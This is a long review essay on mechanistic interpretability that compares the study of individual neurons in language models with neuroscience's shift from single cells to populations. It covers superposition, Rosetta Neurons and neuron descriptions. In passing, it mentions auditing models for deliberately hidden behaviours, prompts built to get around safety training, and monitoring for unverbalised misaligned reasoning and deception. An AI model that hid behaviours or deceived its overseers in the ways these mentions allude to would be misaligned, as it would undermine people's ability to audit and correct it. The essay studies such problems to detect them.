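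In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, the units earlier researchers had used to compare neurons with latents. The matrix between the two explains much of the difference. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed list of 4,096 numbers and adds the result to the MLP's output. One important neuron changes almost all the output coordinates, and each coordinate also contains contributions from thousands of other neurons. A circuit can include that neuron as a single unit, but it needs a large share of the output coordinates to capture the same effect. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because they, unlike the outputs, form a privileged basis.

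Circuits of neurons still had to be slightly larger than circuits of SAE latents until the researchers changed how they chose the units. They ranked units by attribution, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the singular and plural sentences by how much a small change in that activation affects the score gap. This effect varies with the activation, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two sentences, but the results are often noisy in deep networks. A newer method, RelP, freezes part of each nonlinear operation at its current value. Llama's nonlinearity multiplies a number x by σ(x), which depends on x. If σ(x) is 0.8 for a given input, RelP treats the operation as multiplication by 0.8, and a single backward pass through the network then gives every unit's effect.

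With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness when tested in the unsimplified model. That is less than 0.05% of the roughly 460,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons now did as well as latents and, unlike latents, they have no reconstruction error.

The researchers also traced a two-step task. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Researchers at Anthropic had used a trained dictionary to find the same groups in another model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. One "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state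 in most of 50 such questions.

These interventions are good evidence that a few neurons can control a behaviour. The evidence that neurons are individually meaningful is weaker, because the researchers chose the 23 for their descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained. A circuit can be small even if its neurons do unrelated things in other sentences. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In late 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had produced small circuits in a different way, by training transformers with most of their weights kept at zero. There are doubts about whether those circuits faithfully reflect how the models work.

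### Neurons that recur across models

If a neuron reflects a pattern in the data and not an accident of training, other models should have a similar one. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They gave pairs of language models the same set of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons Rosetta Neurons if each was the other's closest match. They did the same for vision models.

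In both cases, the number of Rosetta Neurons followed a power law:

R = c × N^α

Here N is the number of neurons in each model, c is a constant, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a 50-fold increase. If α is 0.6, the largest models have about ten times as many Rosetta Neurons as the smallest, but the share of their neurons that are Rosetta Neurons is a fifth as large. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number of matches did not grow systematically with size.

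Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew. In the language models, Dravid and colleagues compared the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary. In larger models, the Rosetta Neurons' vectors aligned more strongly with those of a few particular tokens, while the other neurons showed almost no such preference. For one family of vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's 20 most activating images had a single feature in common. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the rest.

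Dravid and colleagues used one Rosetta Neuron's activation to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.98, compared with 0.06 for choosing at random. A neuron that also activated on JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09. The researchers then trained an older model on the code each neuron had selected, and the Rosetta Neuron's selection was almost as useful as a perfect selection of JavaScript. This is one chosen example, but it passes a test that many supposed detectors in image classifiers would fail.

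Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for neurons. They assume that the importance of the rth most important feature is proportional to r^−β, where β is greater than 1. The isolation of a feature, s, measures how far it dominates the neuron that represents it best. The network has a total amount of isolation to distribute, proportional to its number of neurons, and making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. The best distribution is

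s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest.

For example, suppose β is 2, r₀ is 10, and a neuron needs an isolation of at least 3 to have a match in another model. The most important feature has an isolation of 99, the fifth has 3, and the tenth has 0, so five features have matching neurons. With roughly four times as many neurons, r₀ doubles to 20. Ten features then have matching neurons, and the isolation of the fifth rises from 3 to 15. In general, the exponent is 1/β, so the measured values correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

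This theory assumes that networks use superposition, and it predicts that most neurons in large models will remain mixtures. The measurements fit the prediction but don't establish it. A neuron with no match in the other model could still have a clear meaning that the other model represents differently. The researchers also describe their measures of selectivity as proxies. Four months later, another researcher argued that there was hardly any mixture to explain.

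### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Nick Cammarata helped describe the InceptionV1 neuron as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, while working at the AI company Goodfire, he withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

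The 2020 team had rejected a shared shape because of the images they generated to activate the neuron, so the new interpretation has to account for those images. Unlike the old one, it also predicts that other V shapes should activate the neuron and that removing the V from a picture of a cat should stop it from responding. If the new interpretation is right, the neuron is another unit that looks mixed only because researchers described its inputs with the wrong variables.

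A second correction bears more directly on superposition. The 2020 team had shown a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to several dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

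He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret when he first studied the network, but 99 to 100% were in the retrained version. He blames the original result on faults in the architecture that overloaded the late layers, and on weak interpretability tools that made the problem look worse. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, we would instead expect networks with fewer neurons to combine more unrelated things.

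These experiments are good evidence that architecture affects how interpretable neurons are. They are less decisive about the original network, because a better architecture could have removed superposition that was present in the original. So Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons during training. He found that they expanded to cover closely related features rather than combining arbitrary ones.

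He calls this process recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

The risk is that almost any two things can be linked by a long enough chain of sensible steps. Supporters of grandmother cells could similarly rescue their idea by saying that a cell represents a broader concept. Watching a neuron develop provides much better evidence than a chain a researcher thinks of afterwards, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order.

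Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles" of a neuron. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

Much of the gap could come from changes in definition. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative is polysemantic by the older definition, even though each sign has a clear meaning. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on how many weak activations researchers include and what they treat as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* but weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came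 just before the word "boat", a pattern the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Better tools can raise the percentage by revealing real regularities, but a more lenient standard would raise it too.

### How many activations can we ignore?

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

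The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They concluded that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme (above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd), and that these are the activations a description needs to explain.

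*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, examined whether this result applies more widely. It measured the share of neurons that 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons kept rose, because the total grew much faster than the share fell.

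| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These models have a single MLP in each layer. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When inneratom-ai included this expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together gave a better selection, which needed 12%.

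The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only legal text to an expert, that expert's neurons will never respond to recipes, even if they would have responded to one they received. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering program made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

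Arora's figure of 200 neurons is compatible with the 286,000 in the table because it is for choosing a verb, while the larger figure is for keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact. Both counts support the claim that activity is sparse, but they don't make a large model easy to explain. Even with a perfect label for each neuron, explaining a single token would involve hundreds of thousands of labelled activations.

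An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, so a 2.9% increase adds 0.058. If removing weak activations raised the loss on one token in 10,000 by 10, the average would rise by only 0.001. Weak activations could therefore be essential to unusual behaviour, which is often what safety researchers want to find, even if removing them barely changes the average loss.

### Descriptions that predict activations

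Each time a neuron activated, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes", even if the texts that caused them did not look alike. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. Some were still polysemantic, with more than one important mode.

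AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate strongly in a passage. This is a fairly easy test, because the passages that strongly activated the neuron were compared with random text. "The Rocky Mountains" would be an inaccurate description of a neuron that responds only to Colorado, but it would still do well because few random passages mention mountains.

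In the harder simulation test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from its description. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and this replacement repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. A vague description would do poorly, because the predicted values must match when the neuron is active and how strongly. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This confirms that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, though a neuron might also respond to things that nobody described.

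The pseudonymous paper *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) points out that all such results depend on the texts researchers use. It suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, on invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. Interpretability researchers hope to anticipate behaviour that has not yet occurred, and a description that works on ordinary documents may fail to predict it. Experimenters who recorded concept cells likewise could not be sure how the cells would respond to pictures they never showed, but researchers can run these tests on an open model whenever they like.

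### What a neuron adds

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, proposed judging neurons by their output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* starts from the fact that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever activated it. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated texts may therefore make the same contribution in each case.

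One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the word "John" when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

The figure is striking, but it concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, whereas earlier researchers asked about the range of situations in which a polysemantic neuron is active. The John neuron has one meaning if the concept is the word "John", and two if the concepts are a hacking tool and an apostle. The word is the right choice for explaining why the model produced "John", but someone who used the neuron to detect password cracking would get false positives from text about the apostle.

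Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's contribution means the same thing throughout the model by moving its output to other layers. The contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes one reason to think that neurons in different layers can't be compared.

Facts were harder to locate. To make the model get a fact wrong, the researchers usually had to change many neurons, so no single neuron stored it. But most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers describe facts as distributed but still readable. Their interventions show that facts are distributed. The claim that they are readable depends on judging which concepts are related to a fact, and a loose standard would count many neurons as related.

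In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than this kind of classifier in 2025. Neurons did better at steering: adding their output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Neurons need no extra training, a practical advantage over SAEs even when the results are no better.

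### Where superposition might remain

Neither interpretable nor polysemantic neurons settle whether language models use superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The success of SAEs is therefore also weak evidence for it.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides may be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, since Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 112 neurons for each number in its stream. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If she is right,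 a concept's direction in the stream could still overlap with many others while the neurons that add to it have clear meanings.

The mathematics gives her some support. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes storing features from computing with them. To recover every possible combination of K active features with a single set of weighted sums, a layer needs a width that grows almost as fast as K², which is 90,000 for 300 active features. A slower search for the sparsest explanation needs a width proportional to K, but a neuron can't perform that search because it takes only one weighted sum of its inputs before its nonlinearity. However, a network only has to handle the combinations that matter for its predictions, so it may need much less width than recovering every combination would require.

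Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, are "neurons in disguise". This suggests that training a dictionary sometimes rediscovers units the model already had. The paper also compared a "teacher" network with a narrower "student". About 9% of the teacher's neurons had a direct counterpart in the student. Another 7% had no counterpart, but the student's activity still seemed to represent them, as we would expect if it used superposition. The measure is crude, because the student's neurons predicted 62% of the variance in a typical neuron from this 7%, but also 53% for neurons that were supposedly not represented at all.

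Other researchers doubt that the choice of unit matters as much as Cammarata suggests. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Potts's description is fair for the audit of Qwen3-32B, but less fair for the retraining experiments or Goodfire's later tests. Hilton's objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear label, because researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine.

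Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has meanwhile become less focused on decomposing models by any method. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully through their components. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

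## How closely the two histories match

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both started with single neurons, found many that fitted no simple description, and then looked for meaning in patterns across many neurons. If AI researchers took these steps independently, the match would suggest that anyone who studies a large network of simple units will end up changing methods in the same way. But they may have copied the steps from neuroscience, in which case the second history adds little evidence for that conclusion.

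### Borrowed ideas

The two fields share an ancestor in Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 description of the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how this attempt to explain the nervous system accidentally laid a foundation for AI. Grace Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the design of convolutional networks is also based partly on the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. So when AI researchers looked for a face neuron in 2012, both the artificial neurons they studied and the question they asked came from neuroscience.

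They also took the mathematics of sparse coding, which became the basis of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An astronomy paper, *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), traces the method from Olshausen and Field's work on vision to the dictionaries trained on language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out a limitation that SAEs inherited from sparse coding. If two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs the data can separate them without further assumptions.

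The link between distributed representation and superposition is harder to establish. Papers on AI often cite Geoffrey Hinton's work from the 1980s alongside the 2022 toy models of superposition, but a citation shows only that someone noticed the resemblance. Hinton's networks also drew more on psychology and computer science than on recordings of brain cells.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, borrowed most openly from neuroscience. Following Barack and Krakauer, they classed research on neurons and circuits as Sherringtonian and proposed a Hopfieldian alternative that starts from representations. They modelled their method on brain scanning and called it linear artificial tomography. To study honesty, for example, they give a model some prompts that require an honest answer and others that don't, record its activations, and fit a linear model to them. Their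 methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the model's ordinary answers.

It is less clear that the method needed neuroscience. Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning, but they also cited Szegedy's 2013 paper, which had already located meaning in the space of activations. They argued against purely circuit-based explanations because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers, but redundant circuits would survive such damage too. A later application, *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024), describes a model's reasoning as movement between representation spaces, but it keeps only the first principal component in each layer it selects. Each "space" is therefore a single direction, and interpretability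 researchers were already using single directions.

Direct testimony also supports independence. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on circuits, opened an essay by admitting that he knew little about neuroscience (Olah, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, 2021). His group found the cat-and-car neuron by inspecting an image classifier. AI researchers most plausibly inherited the search for meaningful neurons from neuroscience, but learned mainly from their own networks how hard many neurons are to interpret. If so, the shared difficulty is better evidence about networks in general than the shared starting point, which is weak evidence because it was inherited.

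### Tools that went back to neuroscience

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscience and AI research as swapping roles. Neuroscientists are training large models on brain recordings and judging them by how well they predict, while AI researchers look for mechanisms inside systems that engineers built for prediction.

Some of this exchange between the fields is older than it looks. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a convolutional SAE for recordings from brain cells. It treats a cell's activity as a sum of short response patterns, each with its own starting time and strength, and allows only a few of them at once. Some dopamine neurons respond both to how much a stimulus stands out and to how valuable it is, and the method can separate these two components in a single neuron on a single trial. Ba's group started this work before SAEs became popular for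 language models. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which proposes SAEs for interpreting a transformer trained on brain recordings, dates the first use of SAEs in neuroscience to over twenty years ago.

Automatic descriptions of neurons are a clearer case of a tool that neuroscientists took from AI. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. They could not show a monkey enough pictures, so they used a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict each cell's response. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and, for each cell, selected the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. A language model compared captions of these pictures and wrote a short hypothesis about the cell. An image generator then made new pictures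 from the hypothesis, and the twin predicted the cell's response to them.

The new pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images in 96.1% of the V4 neurons, compared with about 10% for random photographs. Pictures meant to suppress a cell worked for 97.6% of neurons in V4 but only 56% in V1, perhaps because we lack words for the patterns that suppress V1 cells. Lad and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments underestimated how interpretable single neurons are, because a few hundred or thousand stimuli may not include the one a cell responds to most strongly. A small set of pictures can also leave out unrelated images that the cell responds to, which makes it look more selective than it is.

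These percentages describe the twin's predictions, and the researchers did not check them in live monkeys. Olah had raised this problem in 2021, noting that a picture designed with an artificial stand-in might contain things that excite the stand-in but have no effect on the real cell.

In *Can neurons speak?*, Marin-Llobet, Hakim and colleagues (2026) decoded what mice were watching. They trained a network to predict CLIP's activations for each film frame from the mice's spikes, then gave the predicted activations to a language model, which wrote a sentence about the scene. They needed about 30 cells from V1, or 50 to 100 from other visual regions, before the sentences beat a random caption. For photographs not used in training, the sentences were only slightly more similar to the right caption (a score of 0.28) than to a wrong one (0.22).

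The two experiments are compatible, although one seems to favour single neurons and the other populations. A short description may correctly predict what excites a cell even if the cell's activity carries very little information about which scene is in view.

### Different reasons for the same move

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) attributes neuroscientists' focus on single neurons partly to limited recording instruments, as Yuste does. But instruments can't be the whole explanation, because AI researchers never had this limit and also started with single neurons. They inherited some of the habit from neuroscience, but a neuron is also an obvious part of the system, and labelling the parts is a natural way to begin. Better instruments later helped neuroscientists study populations, but they can't explain why AI researchers moved on from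 single neurons.

The confusing responses seen in both fields more plausibly share a cause. Ba calls brain cells polysemantic and says they encode several concepts in superposition. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) treats mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as one topic. The two terms describe similar observations, but the usual explanations for them are nearly opposite.

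| | Mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest example | two statements, three cells | three features, two neurons |
| Number of dimensions | more than the number of variables | fewer than the number of features |
| Benefit | a simple readout can separate more combinations | the network can represent more features |
| Cost | learning about one variable generalises less well | features interfere with each other |
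| Do features have to be rare? | no | yes |
| Likely effect of extra neurons | room for more combinations | less need to share neurons |

A network could use mixed selectivity and superposition at once. But Rigotti's evidence that mixed cells help monkeys with a difficult task doesn't suggest that language models are short of neurons. If language models use superposition, that wouldn't show that the prefrontal cortex is compressing anything either.

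Neuroscientists who stopped labelling cells mostly turned to subspaces and trajectories, whereas AI researchers trained dictionaries in the hope of finding new units with clear labels. Neither field has settled on one approach. Barez and colleagues identify six research orientations in interpretability, each with different trade-offs between completeness, resources required and applicability.

The recent return to single neurons is a closer match. Lad's group attributes some of the apparent messiness of brain cells to experiments with too few stimuli, and Cammarata attributes some of it in artificial neurons to weak tools. If both are right, researchers in both fields gave up on some neurons too early because their tests were poor.

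### What AI researchers can see and do

Olah wrote his essay to explain why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's, and he urged colleagues to exploit the advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". The most basic advantage is that AI researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. A neuroscientist who can't tell what a cell does may never have tried the right picture, whereas an AI researcher who has tried millions of inputs has much better grounds for concluding that a neuron has no simple meaning. Neuroscientists' failures to label cells are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers will find.

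AI researchers also know every connection in a network and its strength. A map of the connections in a brain usually doesn't show how strong each one is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Knowing all the weights helps researchers test claims about both single neurons and populations. For example, they can check whether later layers respond to a proposed direction. Neuroscientists who find a manifold in neural activity often can't check whether downstream cells respond to it.

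The advantage of having fewer neurons to study than neuroscientists do has also shrunk since 2021. Because convolutional networks reuse their weights, early vision in InceptionV1 involves only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with roughly 150 million in human V1. A small team could study all 1,000. Llama 3.1 8B has far too many MLP neurons to study by hand, although AI agents can now do much of the labelling.

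Olah also valued being able to generate an input from scratch that strongly activates a neuron. If the result is a complete dog's head, he argued, the neuron must detect the whole head and not just an ear, because everything in the image is there to increase the activation. He noted that the method's settings also influence the image. His team's conclusion about the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata has since withdrawn, relied on images of this kind. The method is harder to use on text, because we can change a pixel slightly but not a word.

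Researchers can also silence or edit any neuron in an artificial network exactly, but the results can still mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of disabling parts of bird brains and language models. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing immediately, but a bird with permanent damage to that region soon recovers its song. Sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, which makes the silenced region look more important than it is. When researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate, so the head can look less important than it is.

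Finally, AI researchers can all study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting cell. Olah's collaborators, for example, all knew that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. Sharing a network helps researchers build on each other's work, at least until a company replaces the model.

### Similar vision, different machinery

The best evidence that brains and artificial networks are alike comes from vision. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments with an image classifier that was trained to name objects, not to reproduce neural activity. Its middle layers best predicted the activity of cells in monkey V4, and its top layers best predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway.

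Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, warn against inferring a common mechanism from good predictions. Ptolemy's theory predicted the planets' positions well but was false. Similarly, AI models trained on simulated orbits predicted them accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests they had not learned the underlying laws. Serre and Pavlick also point out that evolution and development constrain brains in ways that have no equivalent when a company trains a larger model.

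Some differences weaken the case for applying neuroscientists' conclusions about populations to AI. Brain cells are noisy, so an animal benefits from combining many of them. If the noise in each cell is independent, averaging 100 cells cuts the error to a tenth. An artificial neuron gives the same output every time for the same input, so a network doesn't need this kind of population code. Brain cells also communicate by spikes. If the timing of spikes carries information, tuning curves and manifolds based on firing rates both miss part of the code, so neither is a complete precedent for AI.

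Barrett and colleagues note that brains have to be extremely power-efficient, whereas artificial networks have to fit in a computer's memory. Spikes use energy, which favours having many cells and keeping most of them quiet. In an artificial network, an extra neuron takes up memory, but on ordinary hardware an active neuron usually takes no more computation than an inactive one. Artificial networks may therefore be under more pressure than brains to pack several features into each neuron. If so, neuroscientists' successes with single cells make artificial neurons look more promising than they are, though the 2026 results on language models give some reason to doubt that the effect is large.

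Brains also contain many types of cell, while the neurons in an MLP all apply the same function. Cell types give neuroscientists a unit between the single cell and the population. Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated sentences from three types of inhibitory cell, and the sentences from one type differed clearly from those of the other two. Different visual regions, by contrast, gave similar sentences. However, they had only 33 cells of the type that stood out, which is near the minimum for beating a random caption, so poor decoding might explain the difference. If the finding holds up, it will be evidence against treating brain cells as interchangeable coordinates, but it will not apply directly to an MLP.

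Sampling bias makes the evidence from brains less reliable, because electrodes miss quiet cells and familiar pictures produce extra responses. AI researchers can avoid missing quiet neurons, but they introduce another bias when they publish only the most striking ones they find.

The residual stream has no counterpart in the brain. Its numbers have no thresholds or nonlinearities of their own, so Barlow's claims about cells don't apply to them. The objection that only cells, not neural modes, can send signals is also weak here, because layers communicate through whole vectors in the stream. The case for directions in the residual stream is therefore stronger than the case for neural modes in the cortex. The neuroscientists' dispute is most relevant to MLP neurons, which are much more like cells.

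### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Work by Jonas and Kording (2017) bears on whether neuroscientists would understand the brain if they had Olah's advantages. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they tried standard neuroscience methods on a device that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

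Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether each of three games still produced its first image. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors. The transistors that only one game needed are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that the game happened to use during the test and the others didn't. A neuroscientist might mistake some of them for transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

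Tuning curves were just as misleading. The researchers treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the researchers knew from the chip's design that the five they showed were not directly related to brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

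Studying the whole population didn't solve the problem. Jonas and Kording reduced the transistors' activity to six dimensions, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. One dimension closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them didn't reveal how the processor fetches and carries out an instruction. The study therefore supports neither side in the dispute over single neurons and populations.

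Both histories show that complete access to a system isn't enough to understand it. A full map of the neurons and connections in the roundworm *C. elegans* did not explain its behaviour, as He and colleagues note. Barrett and colleagues draw the same conclusion from artificial networks, which remain hard to understand even though researchers can measure everything in them.

Access to the chip was still useful in this study, because the simulation required the wiring map. Jonas and Kording also say that they applied the methods naively, and that they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing, or had known to look for adders. Their lesions only showed whether a game started, so calling something a "Donkey Kong transistor" only helps predict whether the game will start. Some interventions on language models test much more specific predictions. When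 Arora's group suppressed the Texas neurons in Llama, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

A chip is also an imperfect stand-in for either kind of network. Engineers designed it as a hierarchy of modules, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Lindsay thinks artificial networks are better for testing neuroscience's methods, because they are more like brains and nobody knows in advance how they work. Someone who already knows about adders may find them in a chip even with a poor method, but in an unfamiliar network the method has to produce a hypothesis that later experiments confirm.

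### Should AI researchers learn from neuroscience?

*Neuroscience needs behavior* cites the microprocessor study as evidence that interventions alone can't explain a system. Zhonghao He and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They recommend Marr's three levels of analysis, which separate what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry them out. They think researchers studying deception, for instance, have concentrated on which circuits are responsible and paid too little attention to what counts as lying for an AI, or what makes a model lie. Vilas and colleagues (2024) add in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that critics of interpretability raise problems that cognitive neuroscientists have already dealt with at length.

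Barrett and colleagues are more interested in sharing methods. One of their examples, canonical correlation analysis, finds the most correlated directions in two sets of recordings, even if the sets contain different numbers of neurons. AI researchers used an extended version to compare a network with itself at different points in training and found that its early layers settle first.

Hu and colleagues give the most detailed advice, which is to ask separately which unit explains a behaviour, whether the network uses the information found there, what each part does, how the parts depend on each other, and what stays the same in other conditions or networks. An experiment on mice illustrates how parts can depend on each other. A region on each side of the brain helps to prepare movements. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both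 sides, it did not. Each side can therefore maintain the plan for a movement and restore it in the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have shown.

Thompson (2021) notes that not everyone sees promise in bringing neuroscience and AI together, and that even supporters disagree about which results are valuable. A more radical objection is that neuroscience has little success to pass on. Lindsay quotes Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who argued in 2019 that many current approaches may not give neuroscientists the understanding they want. On this view, neuroscientists should instead describe the brain's architecture, its learning rules and the objectives it learns to meet. This proposal might suit neuroscience, but it wouldn't answer interpretability's main question, because a company that trains a language model already knows all three and its researchers still can't say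 how the model reaches most of its answers.

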